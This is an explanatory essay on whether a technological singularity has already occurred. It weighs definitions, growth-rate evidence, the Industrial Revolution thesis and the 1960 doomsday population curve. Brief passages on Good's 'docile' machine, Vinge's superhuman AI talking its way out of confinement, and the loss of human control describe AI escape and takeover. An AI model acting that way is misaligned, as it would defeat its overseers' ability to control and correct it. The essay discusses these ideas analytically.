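# Has a technological singularity already happened?

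## What would it mean for a singularity to have happened?

A technological singularity is a transition, driven by technology, after which human affairs no longer follow their earlier patterns. Most people who use the term have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, and most of them expect the transition to come in some years or decades. Among the minority who disagree, some put the singularity in the nineteenth century, others think it began with the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and a few argue that one could already have happened without anyone noticing.

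People who disagree about whether a singularity has happened often disagree more about what the word means than about history. Someone who means "a lasting jump in economic growth" and someone who means "machines that design better machines" can agree on every fact about the last 250 years and still give opposite answers. Answering the question therefore requires first defining each meaning and what a historian would need to find before saying that kind of singularity had occurred.

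### Where the term comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x approaches zero and has no value at zero. Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as people knew it could not continue. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. Ulam did not record which of them chose the phrase, and the passage does not mention intelligent machines.

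In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

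Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with the idea of superhuman intelligence. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints that recollection along with his January 1983 article in *Omni* magazine, which compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who he thought was still describing ordinary progress. Vinge considered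 superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass audience. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a "future period" of very rapid change in which people merge with their technology. He expected growth rates to stay finite but become so extreme that they would seem to rupture history. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts reconstructs his date for this, about 2045, and finds that it rests largely on extrapolated trends in computer hardware.

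Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and grouped the main ones under accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already described nearly the same three groups, which he called "schools", and complained that people mixed them together. A fourth meaning, the end of human primacy, is useful for questions about the past. Vinge treated it as a consequence of superhuman intelligence, but a historian can look for it separately.

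### Growth that breaks its earlier pattern

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1 per cent a year and doubles about every 70 years. An exponential curve has no special date and never reaches infinity.

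Growth is hyperbolic when its percentage rate rises with size. The simplest formula is N = C/(T − t), where N is the size at date t, C is a constant, and T is the date when the curve reaches infinity. Each doubling on this curve takes half as long as the one before.

| Size (year 0 = 1) | Exponential, doubling every 1,000 years | Hyperbolic, with T = 2000 | World output, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
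| 2 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 4 | 2000 | 1500 | 1570 |
| 8 | 3000 | 1750 | 1765 |
| 16 | 4000 | 1875 | 1860 |
| 32 | 5000 | 1938 | 1900 |
| 64 | 6000 | 1969 | 1940 |
| 128 | 7000 | 1984 | 1960 |
| 256 | 8000 | 1992 | 1975 |
| 512 | 9000 | 1996 | 1995 |

The table shows the year in which each curve reaches a given size. The exponential and hyperbolic columns are calculated, and setting T = 2000 makes both start with the same thousand-year doubling as the real economy. The last column uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, as listed in *Hyperbolic growth*. World output stayed near the hyperbola for almost nineteen centuries and then moved ahead of it. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, and the next took 20, whereas on the hyperbola it would have taken four.

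Felten doubted that a literal singularity was possible, arguing that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human output has done so over the long run. He said that population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, later at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. The table supports Christiano on the long run, though he agreed that growth has been roughly exponential since 1950 and cannot speed up for ever.

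In the growth equations that Sandberg surveys, knowledge or technology, X, feeds back into its own growth, often at a speed proportional to X^φ. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, but if φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg reads this infinity as a sign that the model will stop applying near that date because something left out of it, such as a shortage of resources, will start to matter.

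One can test for a past singularity in this sense by fitting a curve to the data before a candidate date, extending it, and checking whether growth left the curve and stayed off it. The answer depends on the type of curve. The Industrial Revolution was a break if growth before 1800 was exponential. If growth was hyperbolic, the growth rate was already rising, so the Industrial Revolution continued the pattern and the break came in the twentieth century, when the rate stopped rising.

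In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world product with three exponential modes of growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times were 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. His average error was 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the modes, since his formula has many more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola and he had only 54 data points, the oldest of them little better than guesses. But if he is right, growth has jumped abruptly at least twice, which makes "the singularity" a poor name for any one jump.

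A few writers instead use "singularity" for the moment when acceleration gives way to slowdown. The physicist D. J. LePoire fitted S-shaped curves to the history of discoveries in physics and found a midpoint in 1925. In response, Sandberg remarked that on this model the singularity is already past, at least in physics. Yudkowsky objects that calling such a midpoint a singularity is only a definition, with no argument about what follows from it. The objection is fair, although a slowdown matters if people had been relying on the earlier trend.

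### An intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

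He then argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or deliberate prevention.

He supports the first step by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to produce it too. He bases the second on extendible methods, which are methods that their users can easily improve. A learning algorithm is extendible, but copying a human brain neuron by neuron is not, because a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original brain.

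The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop, in which each gain in ability increases the power to make further gains. Later writers call this recursive self-improvement. Chalmers identifies its key assumption, which he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a gain of 10 per cent in one generation allowed only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5, and so on, the machines would keep improving for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent above their starting point.

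Chalmers also distinguishes this process from a "speed explosion", in which machines only get faster. If computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers run on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point. The distinction matters for definitions because a mind can become faster without becoming any better at what it does.

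A historian looking for a past intelligence explosion would need to find a chain of systems, each built by the one before and better at design than its maker, with people no longer supplying the improvements. Chalmers shows that the argument for an explosion works with any mental capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming skill, so the historian would not have to measure intelligence itself. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* names three feedback loops that AI could come to drive: better software, better chip designs, and more chip production. AI would probably drive the software loop first because it has the shortest delays, so an explosion could start there while factories still ran at a human pace.

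### A limit to prediction

No light escapes from behind a black hole's boundary, the event horizon. Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence would set a similar limit on what people could foresee. He believed that science-fiction writers had reached this limit first, because the more carefully they extrapolated, the sooner they arrived at things they could not imagine.

Yudkowsky states the strong version of the claim with a chess example. To know where Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move next, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who could not predict any of its moves could still have predicted that it would beat an amateur. The strong version therefore goes too far, because we may be able to predict some results of a superior mind's actions even when we can't predict the actions themselves.

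This sense is hard to apply to the past. Forecasts made before 1800 about life in 1900 were mostly wrong, but so were forecasts made in 1900 about 2000, and Sandberg notes that experts are usually weak at long-range forecasting with or without a singularity. If the horizon is always a few decades away, it doesn't identify any particular event. A singularity would have shortened the horizon, so that after some date informed people could no longer forecast ten years ahead with the tolerable success they had before. The evidence has to be forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, because almost everything looks foreseeable in hindsight.

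### The end of human primacy

Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. In this sense, a singularity has happened when humans are no longer the most capable agents on the planet and no longer have final control over what happens there.

Both parts of the definition are necessary. A chess program that beats every human player doesn't meet it, because its owner can still switch it off. A plague doesn't meet it either, even if no one can stop it, because it has no aims and makes no decisions. The test is whether there are non-human agents that are better than any person at the activities that determine the course of events, such as research, production, war and government, and whether people could still reverse those agents' decisions if they wanted to.

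The result also depends on who counts as human. Kurzweil expected no distinction between human and machine after the singularity, and called the resulting world "still human". Chalmers counts a sufficiently intelligent person with computer parts in the brain as artificial. The same enhanced engineer would be human under Kurzweil's view but evidence of AI+ under Chalmers's. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, blames much of the confusion in public debate on this mixing of two futures, one in which machines overtake people and another in which people become superintelligent.

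### How the senses come apart

These four descriptions need not all apply to the same event. Eden comes close to saying they do when he holds that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. If all three were required, the Industrial Revolution would not qualify, because it produced no superintelligence. But Eden is summarising forecasts about this century, and developments that forecasters expect together need not always occur together. He also cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity.

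Simple models show that a singularity can occur in one sense without occurring in others. In one that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. The machines start far below humans and attract little notice, then pass through the narrow human range and continue beyond it. Human primacy could end this way without any acceleration or any machine improving another. The physicist Kay Hamacher studied a market in which supply and demand adjust to each other in turn. For some settings, prices become chaotic, small uncertainties grow exponentially, and prediction fails, although nobody in the market is cleverer than anybody else. Humans alone brought about the shift from hunting to farming, which in Hanson's account multiplied the growth rate more than two hundred times.

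An intelligence explosion might even leave human beings in charge. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge thought this impractical, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually talk its way out. This disagreement about what would happen makes sense only because an intelligence explosion and a loss of human control are different things.

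The strongest forms of these claims are incompatible. Yudkowsky points out that extending today's trend in computing power to predict the world of 2099 contradicts both rival schools. If minds beyond ours make the future unknowable, the prediction is worthless, and if they speed up progress, the trend will greatly underestimate it. The milder forms fit together reasonably well, which may be why so many people treat them as one idea.

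### Finished, under way, or past stopping

"The singularity has happened" can mean that the change is complete, that it is under way, or that nobody can stop it any longer, and people easily confuse these claims. An intelligence explosion would be complete once AI++ exists. It is under way once AI systems contribute substantially to designing better successors, though a government might still shut it down at that stage. It is unstoppable when none of Chalmers's defeaters has a realistic chance of occurring.

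A singularity may become unavoidable long before it happens. Vinge argued in 1993 that the economic and military rewards of automation were so great that laws against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. By that reasoning, people could already no longer prevent a singularity, though he did not expect one for at least twelve years and thought they could still influence what kind they got. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that humanity was "in the early stages of this transition", but he expected the singularity itself to be four decades away.

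A process has no single date, because the date depends on whether one marks the first sign, the midpoint or the end. Hanson's figures show how much the choice can matter. He dated each mode from the year when it became the largest contributor to world product. Industry reached that point in 1903 when he added the modes together, but in 2020 when he let them interact, so that industry also helped farming to grow. The two formulas fitted the same data almost equally well. They dated the start of farming to 4700 BC and 4856 BC, a small gap for an event so remote, because that transition was sharp and the industrial one was smooth.

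By 1910, the most recent doubling of the world economy had taken 40 years, compared with a thousand for the first doubling in the table, and by Hanson's simpler formula industry had been the leading mode of growth for seven years. A singularity in the sense of a break in growth had therefore already happened. An intelligence explosion had not, since no machine could design anything, and Good's definition would not appear for another 55 years. Hanson's other formula dates the changeover to industry after 1910, so even people who agree on what "singularity" means can disagree about the year.

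Four candidates for a singularity that has already happened, or has at least begun, are worth testing:

- **The nineteenth century.** The statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that the Industrial Revolution and its aftermath already fit the description.
- **A trend that broke off around 1960.** World population had been following a hyperbola, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended to infinity in November 2026, and then its growth slowed.
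- **The AI of the mid-2020s.** Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the takeoff had started.
- **An event nobody noticed.** People might be living with the results of a singularity and take them for the ordinary state of the world.

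## Was the Industrial Revolution the singularity?

The best-known claim that the singularity happened in the nineteenth century comes from a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010). Shalizi wrote that people call the singularity the Industrial Revolution or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was "over by the close of 1918". Historians use "the long nineteenth century" for the years from the French Revolution to the Russian one. The "past light-cone" in the title is a physics term for the set of events that could have influenced the present moment.

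Shalizi called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion" and set it out as a checklist, with the word "Check" after each item and no figures. As an argument it has three steps:

1. A singularity is any period with six features: unpredictable exponential growth of technology, a disorienting change in human life, the conquest of space and time, an embrace of the fusion of people and machines, vast inhuman systems of calculation and control, and a drive in those systems to expand.
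2. The long nineteenth century had all six.
3. So the long nineteenth century was a singularity.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Shalizi did not defend the first premise. The features he lists are roughly those that science fiction gives to a future singularity, except that he does not require superhuman intelligence. The second premise is a historical claim, and much of it can be measured.

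### Testing the six features

The number of scientific journals is one measure of how fast technical knowledge grew. Hanson reports that it has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. *The Coal Question* (1865), by the economist W. S. Jevons, is a good example of extrapolation failing "even when attempted by geniuses". Jevons calculated that British coal consumption would pass 2,600 million tons in 1961 if it kept growing at 3.5 per cent a year. He concluded that this was impossible and that Britain's progress would have to stall. Britain burned about 200 million tons in 1961, and its economy was several times larger than in Jevons's day, partly because it had turned to oil.

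Total output was easier to predict, at least in hindsight. Hanson fitted a sum of four exponential curves to the data up to 1900, and it implied that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000. Output grew an estimated 37-fold. But his preferred formula gave only 22-fold, and he chose both formulas at the end of the century, when he already knew almost all of its growth. Nobody could have foreseen what the output would consist of. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. Shalizi's first feature therefore holds much better for the content of technology than for the size of the economy.

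The disorienting change in how people lived is easy to document in the countries that industrialised early. The share of British workers who farmed fell from about a third in 1801 to less than a tenth in 1901. Before industrialisation, ordinary people's living standards had barely changed for millennia. In an essay for Equitable Growth, DeLong notes that human heights show no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the eve of industry, because most people were poor enough for malnutrition to stunt them. Shalizi's end date of 1918 is a problem because most people in Asia and Africa still lived by farming then, so the transformation he declared over had not yet reached most of humanity.

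Travel and communication times changed more than anything else on the list. A coach from London to Edinburgh took about ten days in the 1750s, and the fastest train of 1888 took less than eight hours. News of Abraham Lincoln's shooting in April 1865 took twelve days to cross the Atlantic by ship. A lasting telegraph cable opened the following year and cut that to minutes. *Singularities in the rearview mirror* (Sutherland, 2014) quotes the writer Jo Walton describing the novelist George Eliot, who saw the railway transform the world of her childhood, as "someone who had lived through a singularity".

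The fusion of people and machines is the weakest item. People did come to depend on machines. Steam engines in British industry supplied roughly 35,000 horsepower in 1800 and nearly 10 million in 1907. A labourer can sustain about a tenth of a horsepower, so the 1907 figure equals the power of nearly 100 million labourers, in a country of about 40 million people. But people remained physically separate from the machines they used, as weavers did from power looms. Shalizi wrote of an "embrace" of fusion, which suggests an attitude more than a fact, and some artists did hold that attitude. The Italian poet F. T. Marinetti declared in his Futurist manifesto of 1909 that a racing car was more beautiful than a famous Greek statue, but one artistic movement is weak evidence about humanity as a whole.

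Shalizi used "vast, inhuman distributed systems" to mean markets and bureaucracies, which he called "the coldest of all cold monsters", Nietzsche's phrase for the state. Bureaucracies certainly grew. The United States government had about 4,800 civilian employees in 1816 and almost 400,000 in 1911, an increase of about eightyfold while the population grew elevenfold. Bureaucracies also began to calculate by machine. The 1890 census used electric punched-card tabulators to count 63 million people. These figures measure size and reach, not intelligence. Shalizi himself denied that such systems are intelligent, at least "as we experience intelligence".

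Those systems did spread. European states and their former colonies held about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914, while exports of goods rose from about 1 per cent of world output in 1820 to about 8 per cent in 1913. The international relations scholar George Lawson (2016) attributes the West's rise in that century to trade, transfers of technology, exchanges of ideas and the extraction of wealth from colonies. But Shalizi went too far in calling the drive to expand "implacable", because political decisions could halt the expansion and even reverse it. After two wars and a decade of tariffs, exports had fallen back to between 5 and 6 per cent of world output by 1950, and most of the colonies became independent soon afterwards.

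The second premise therefore holds for the rich countries, but not for the world as a whole by 1918. Even for the rich countries, the word "implacable" has to be dropped, and the fusion of people and machines is doubtful.

### One lifetime, or two centuries

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson reached a similar conclusion in an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine, citing his mother's life as evidence. She grew up in a small town in western Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city. Her family went there once a year, after selling the tobacco crop, and the trip took a night by steamboat. Then a relative bought a Ford, which cut the trip to an hour. She flew to her son's wedding in New York in three hours, and two weeks before she died her daughter called her from Thailand.

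Bisson thought that technology had followed an S-shaped curve, which began about 500 years ago with printing and the European voyages to America, rose steeply around 1900, and has since flattened. He thought later inventions only refine earlier ones, as the airliner refines the early propeller plane and the iPod refines the wind-up gramophone. His example of the drive to the city, which still takes an hour, supports him on travel. He was wrong that computers would never tell people anything that people had not told them to say, since AI systems now produce results that nobody supplied. Even Moll and Imas (2026), who answer "Probably not" to the question in their title, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening.

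Whether the curve has flattened therefore depends on which technology you follow. Bisson has much better evidence for how fast the change was than for its having ended. He also places most of its steepest part after the year when Shalizi thought the change was over.

The economist Brad DeLong adopted Shalizi's thesis but tested it differently. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) argued that before about 1750 the economy changed so slowly that it was the background to history. An economy worked much the same at the end of a century as at the start, and even a 500-year history showed recurring cycles more than development. After 1750, changes in how people made and used the necessities of life became the main force in the history of a single century. DeLong's test is whether human affairs kept to their earlier patterns, which is the core of the definition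 of a singularity, and it does not require machine minds or infinite growth.

DeLong divided the change into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns he expected the rest of the world to grow into. He considered the transformation incomplete because, when he wrote, only 10 per cent of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year. He expected the others to take much of the next two centuries to reach that level. On his account, the singularity has begun and cannot be undone, but it has not finished. This fits the evidence better than Shalizi's date of 1918.

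### Singularity or aberration

The idea then reached political science. Lawson and Barry Buzan had urged scholars of international relations to draw lessons from the nineteenth century. Musgrave and Nexon (2013), in *Singularity or Aberration?*, replied that the period might have been an aberration, during which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the traditional centres of power and wealth. It might instead have been a singularity, in which industrial takeoff permanently changed how politics, culture and economics relate to one another. Either way, they argued, it may hold fewer lessons for the present than Buzan and Lawson hoped.

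Unlike a singularity, an aberration ends, so the two readings lead to different predictions. Both could be right about different parts of the change. By 2013, DeLong already placed East Asian cities alongside those of the North Atlantic at the leading edge of the new way of life. If that continues, the West's lead will have been temporary, but the machines, the higher incomes and the decline of farm work will have outlasted it.

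Musgrave and Nexon (2016), in *The global transformation*, later objected that Buzan and Lawson's book on the period had no explicit theory of change and so could not explain why the nineteenth century was unusual. Shalizi's checklist has the same gap, since it includes no cause and no measure of how large a change must be.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's growth modes provide a way to measure a singularity and a partial explanation of its cause. He suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The new activity then grows at its own rate within the old economy until it is large enough to determine the overall growth rate. Scientific journals, whose number was already doubling every 15 years in the eighteenth century, seem to be an example of such an activity, though Hanson thinks the match in growth rates suggests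 this "only weakly".

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and very rapid change. He judged that the Industrial Revolution clearly qualified. The doubling time of world output had fallen from about 900 years to about 15, making growth about 60 times as fast. By the same standard, farming was also a singularity, since it made growth about 250 times as fast.

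Hanson estimated the size of a possible next jump by assuming it would resemble the earlier ones. The table uses the formula he preferred in his 2000 paper, in which the growth of animal brains is the mode before hunting.

| Change of mode | Old doubling time | New doubling time | Speed-up | Next doubling time if the speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunting | 34 million years | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | 2.1 weeks |
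| Hunting to farming | 224,000 years | 909 years | about 250-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 years | 6.3 years | about 145-fold | 2.3 weeks |

The last column is 6.3 years, the doubling time Hanson fitted to industry, divided by each speed-up. Even at the slowest of these rates, output would grow more than six-million-fold in a year.

The close agreement between the rows gives a false impression of precision. With Hanson's other formula, the sum of four exponentials, the same method gave next doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. His published estimates varied too. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a range of one month to four years, and the abstract of a later version mentions days. The 2008 article gave a week to a month, although an economy that doubles every 15 years and speeds up between 60 and 250 times would double in three weeks to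 three months. Starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years roughly gives the article's range. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson remarked that the article's opening was a bit too bold, and that his own last draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

The data are also poor. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls the method behind all six long-run population series it considered "educated guess-work". For the period since 1800, DeLong multiplied output per person by four to allow for new kinds of goods, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, so two of the doublings he credits to industry come from this adjustment. The first row of the table compares the size of animals' brains with the number of human beings, so only two rows concern economies.

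None of this seriously weakens the claim about the past. Even without DeLong's fourfold allowance, or with the ancient population estimates changed by half, growth after 1800 is still many times faster than in the farming era. The forecast is far weaker because it depends on treating two or three ratios as a law. Hanson noted in 2008 that the hunting economy had doubled nine times, the farming economy seven and the industrial economy already ten, so by this count the next transition seemed overdue. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 10 per cent would double an economy in about seven years, far longer than the two weeks in the forecast.

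### Galor's third transition

The economist Oded Galor (2026) thinks the Industrial Revolution was important but that the decisive break is still ahead. In *The Third Great Transition*, published on 23 November, he counts the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution as the first two great transitions. He expects the third to come when AI can innovate without people.

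He starts from the puzzle that AI has advanced quickly, yet economy-wide productivity growth has not sped up. In his model, AI runs into diminishing returns as it advances relative to the technological frontier, so AI capability ends up growing at the same rate as technological knowledge, and productivity can keep rising at a steady pace. But the level of AI capability still rises. Once it crosses a threshold, AI systems innovate on their own and improve themselves, and the old steady state no longer exists. The economy then moves either to a much higher steady growth rate or to growth that accelerates without end.

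Galor's earlier "unified growth theory" was meant to explain, among other things, why prosperity rose so dramatically in the last two centuries after millennia of near stagnation. In that theory, as in his account of AI, he looks for causes that operate long before the change shows up in the figures. If he is right about AI, we can't tell from calm productivity statistics whether a transition is close, far away or not coming at all. A better test is whether AI systems can innovate without human help. Galor calls the build-up inexorable, but he assumes that capability will keep rising until it reaches the threshold.

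Shalizi treats the industrial transformation as everything people mean by a singularity, while Galor treats it as the second in a series of such transformations, with people still supplying the new ideas. The two could still agree on everything that happened before 1918.

### Objections and replies

Vinge would have rejected Shalizi's thesis because no mind above the human level appeared in the nineteenth century. Shalizi's defenders can reply that the earliest use of "singularity" for history, in Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, refers to accelerating progress and mentions no such mind. They can also point to feedback between machines. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made parts for better machine tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models AI as the latest form of a process of automation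 that has run for at least 200 years. But people supplied every improvement to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, so it was not an intelligence explosion. It also did not end human primacy, unless markets and bureaucracies count as superhuman agents.

Growth also stayed finite. Aghion and colleagues use "singularities" for cases in which machine intelligence or economic growth becomes unbounded in finite time, and this did not happen after the steam engine. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that income per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady 2 per cent or so a year for 150 years. At that rate it doubled every 35 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. But requiring infinite growth would rule out every possible singularity, including Kurzweil's, so a usable standard has to be finite. Hanson's figures imply that the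 growth rate of world output rose from about 0.08 per cent a year to nearly 5 per cent, which is a break by any reasonable measure. The steady growth that followed is evidence against a singularity only if a singularity has to keep accelerating.

Makrehchi (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that no past transition was a strict singularity because societies eventually brought each one under control with new norms and institutions. The adaptation was slow. The professor interviewed in the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026) points out that the benefits of the factory system took decades to reach most of the population. But factory laws, trade unions and public schooling show that people could still direct the change. This is strong evidence against a loss of human control, but much weaker evidence against a break in the pattern of human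 affairs, because a society that has to invent new institutions to cope has already broken with its old pattern.

The hardest objection for Shalizi to answer is that his conclusion lets in too many other events. If the Industrial Revolution was a singularity, then perhaps farming, language and the origin of life were too. Hanson accepts much of this. He wrote in 2008 that the next singularity would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth", since one might also count the start of brain growth in animals and the start of the human line, though he considered those very speculative. But using one term for such different events does little to help us understand any of them.

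A technological singularity by definition needs technology, which rules out the first cells. Language is harder to exclude, but the claim that it was a singularity can't be tested, because nobody can date its origin closely or measure growth before and after it. Farming remains a candidate because it was a technology and, by Hanson's figures, sped up growth four times as much as industry did. It also transformed lives, often for the worse. DeLong (2026) says in *WEEK 2*, a page for his course on economic history, that people who gave up foraging for crops became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal".

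Farming fits Shalizi's list less well than industry does. Early farmers did not conquer distance, and they had no machines to merge with. Hanson estimates that the change also took a few millennia, compared with a few centuries for industry. No early farmer could have watched it happen as Bisson's mother watched hers. A reviewer of Buzan and Lawson's book for the blog The Disorder of Things says they are betting that no other century changed so much for so many, with the possible exception of the move to settled agriculture. The reviewer adds that this goes against the recent trend, because treating the nineteenth century as a "great divide" has fallen out of favour.

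That leaves one or two past singularities, depending on whether we use Shalizi's features or Hanson's growth rates. If there have been two, singularities are still rare, but having had one doesn't rule out another.

Hanson's case for counting the Industrial Revolution as a singularity fails, however, if growth was already hyperbolic before it. Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* raises the possibility that growth accelerated continuously instead of entering a new mode. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) fits a single hyperbola to two thousand years of population growth, with a break only in the 1960s and 1970s, when computers came into wide use.

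## Was world population heading for a singularity before 1960?

The idea that one hyperbola could describe two thousand years of population growth became famous in 1960. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them that reached infinity late in 2026. The full title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

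If the curve described something real, world population was heading for a mathematical singularity until something stopped it, and Hanson's industrial break was only part of the growth leading towards it.

### How the curve reaches infinity

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, until the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that the human growth rate might instead rise with population, because people can communicate and so form coalitions. Eventually humanity is in effect a single coalition playing a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play that game better.

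In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to population. If N is the population, t the date and k a constant, the growth rate is kN, and the number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population:

dN/dt = kN × N = kN²

Dividing both sides by N² gives (1/N²) dN/dt = k. The left side is the speed at which 1/N falls, so 1/N goes down by the same amount, k, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero on a definite date. Call that date T. Then 1/N = k(T − t), and turning both sides upside down gives

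N = C/(T − t), where C = 1/k.

The reciprocal 1/N falls to zero in a straight line, and N becomes infinite when 1/N reaches zero.

Von Foerster and colleagues did not assume that the feedback had exactly this strength. They let the data choose the power of (T − t), and the best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power is so close to 1 that the simple equation is nearly exact. Under this formula, population always doubles in about half the time left before the final date. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left, so the formula gives 179 billion / 66.87^0.99, or 2.79 billion people. For 2016 it gives 16.9 billion.

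The table compares the formula with the actual world population. The actual figures up to 1990 are from the list in economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are rounded modern estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
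| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2016 | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8.0 |

For more than thirty years, there were more people than the doomsday formula predicted. The public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time, but he was wrong. In 1987 the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), writes that population has been below the formula's prediction since about 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday.

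The growth rate had started falling much earlier. The formula implies average growth of 1.6 per cent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 in the 1970s and 2.4 in the 1980s, whereas Kremer's figures are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. Population had grown faster than the formula implied in the 1950s and 1960s, so the total didn't fall behind the formula until the 1990s. One could therefore date the end of the hyperbola to that decade or to the 1960s, when the growth rate peaked.

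The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives perhaps the simplest evidence that hyperbolic growth ended. World population took 48 years to double from two billion to four, and another 48 to double again to eight. If growth had stayed hyperbolic, the second doubling would have taken 24 years.

### Kremer's loop of people, ideas and food

Coalitions against nature are a vague sort of cause. Kremer proposed a more definite one, which rests on two assumptions.

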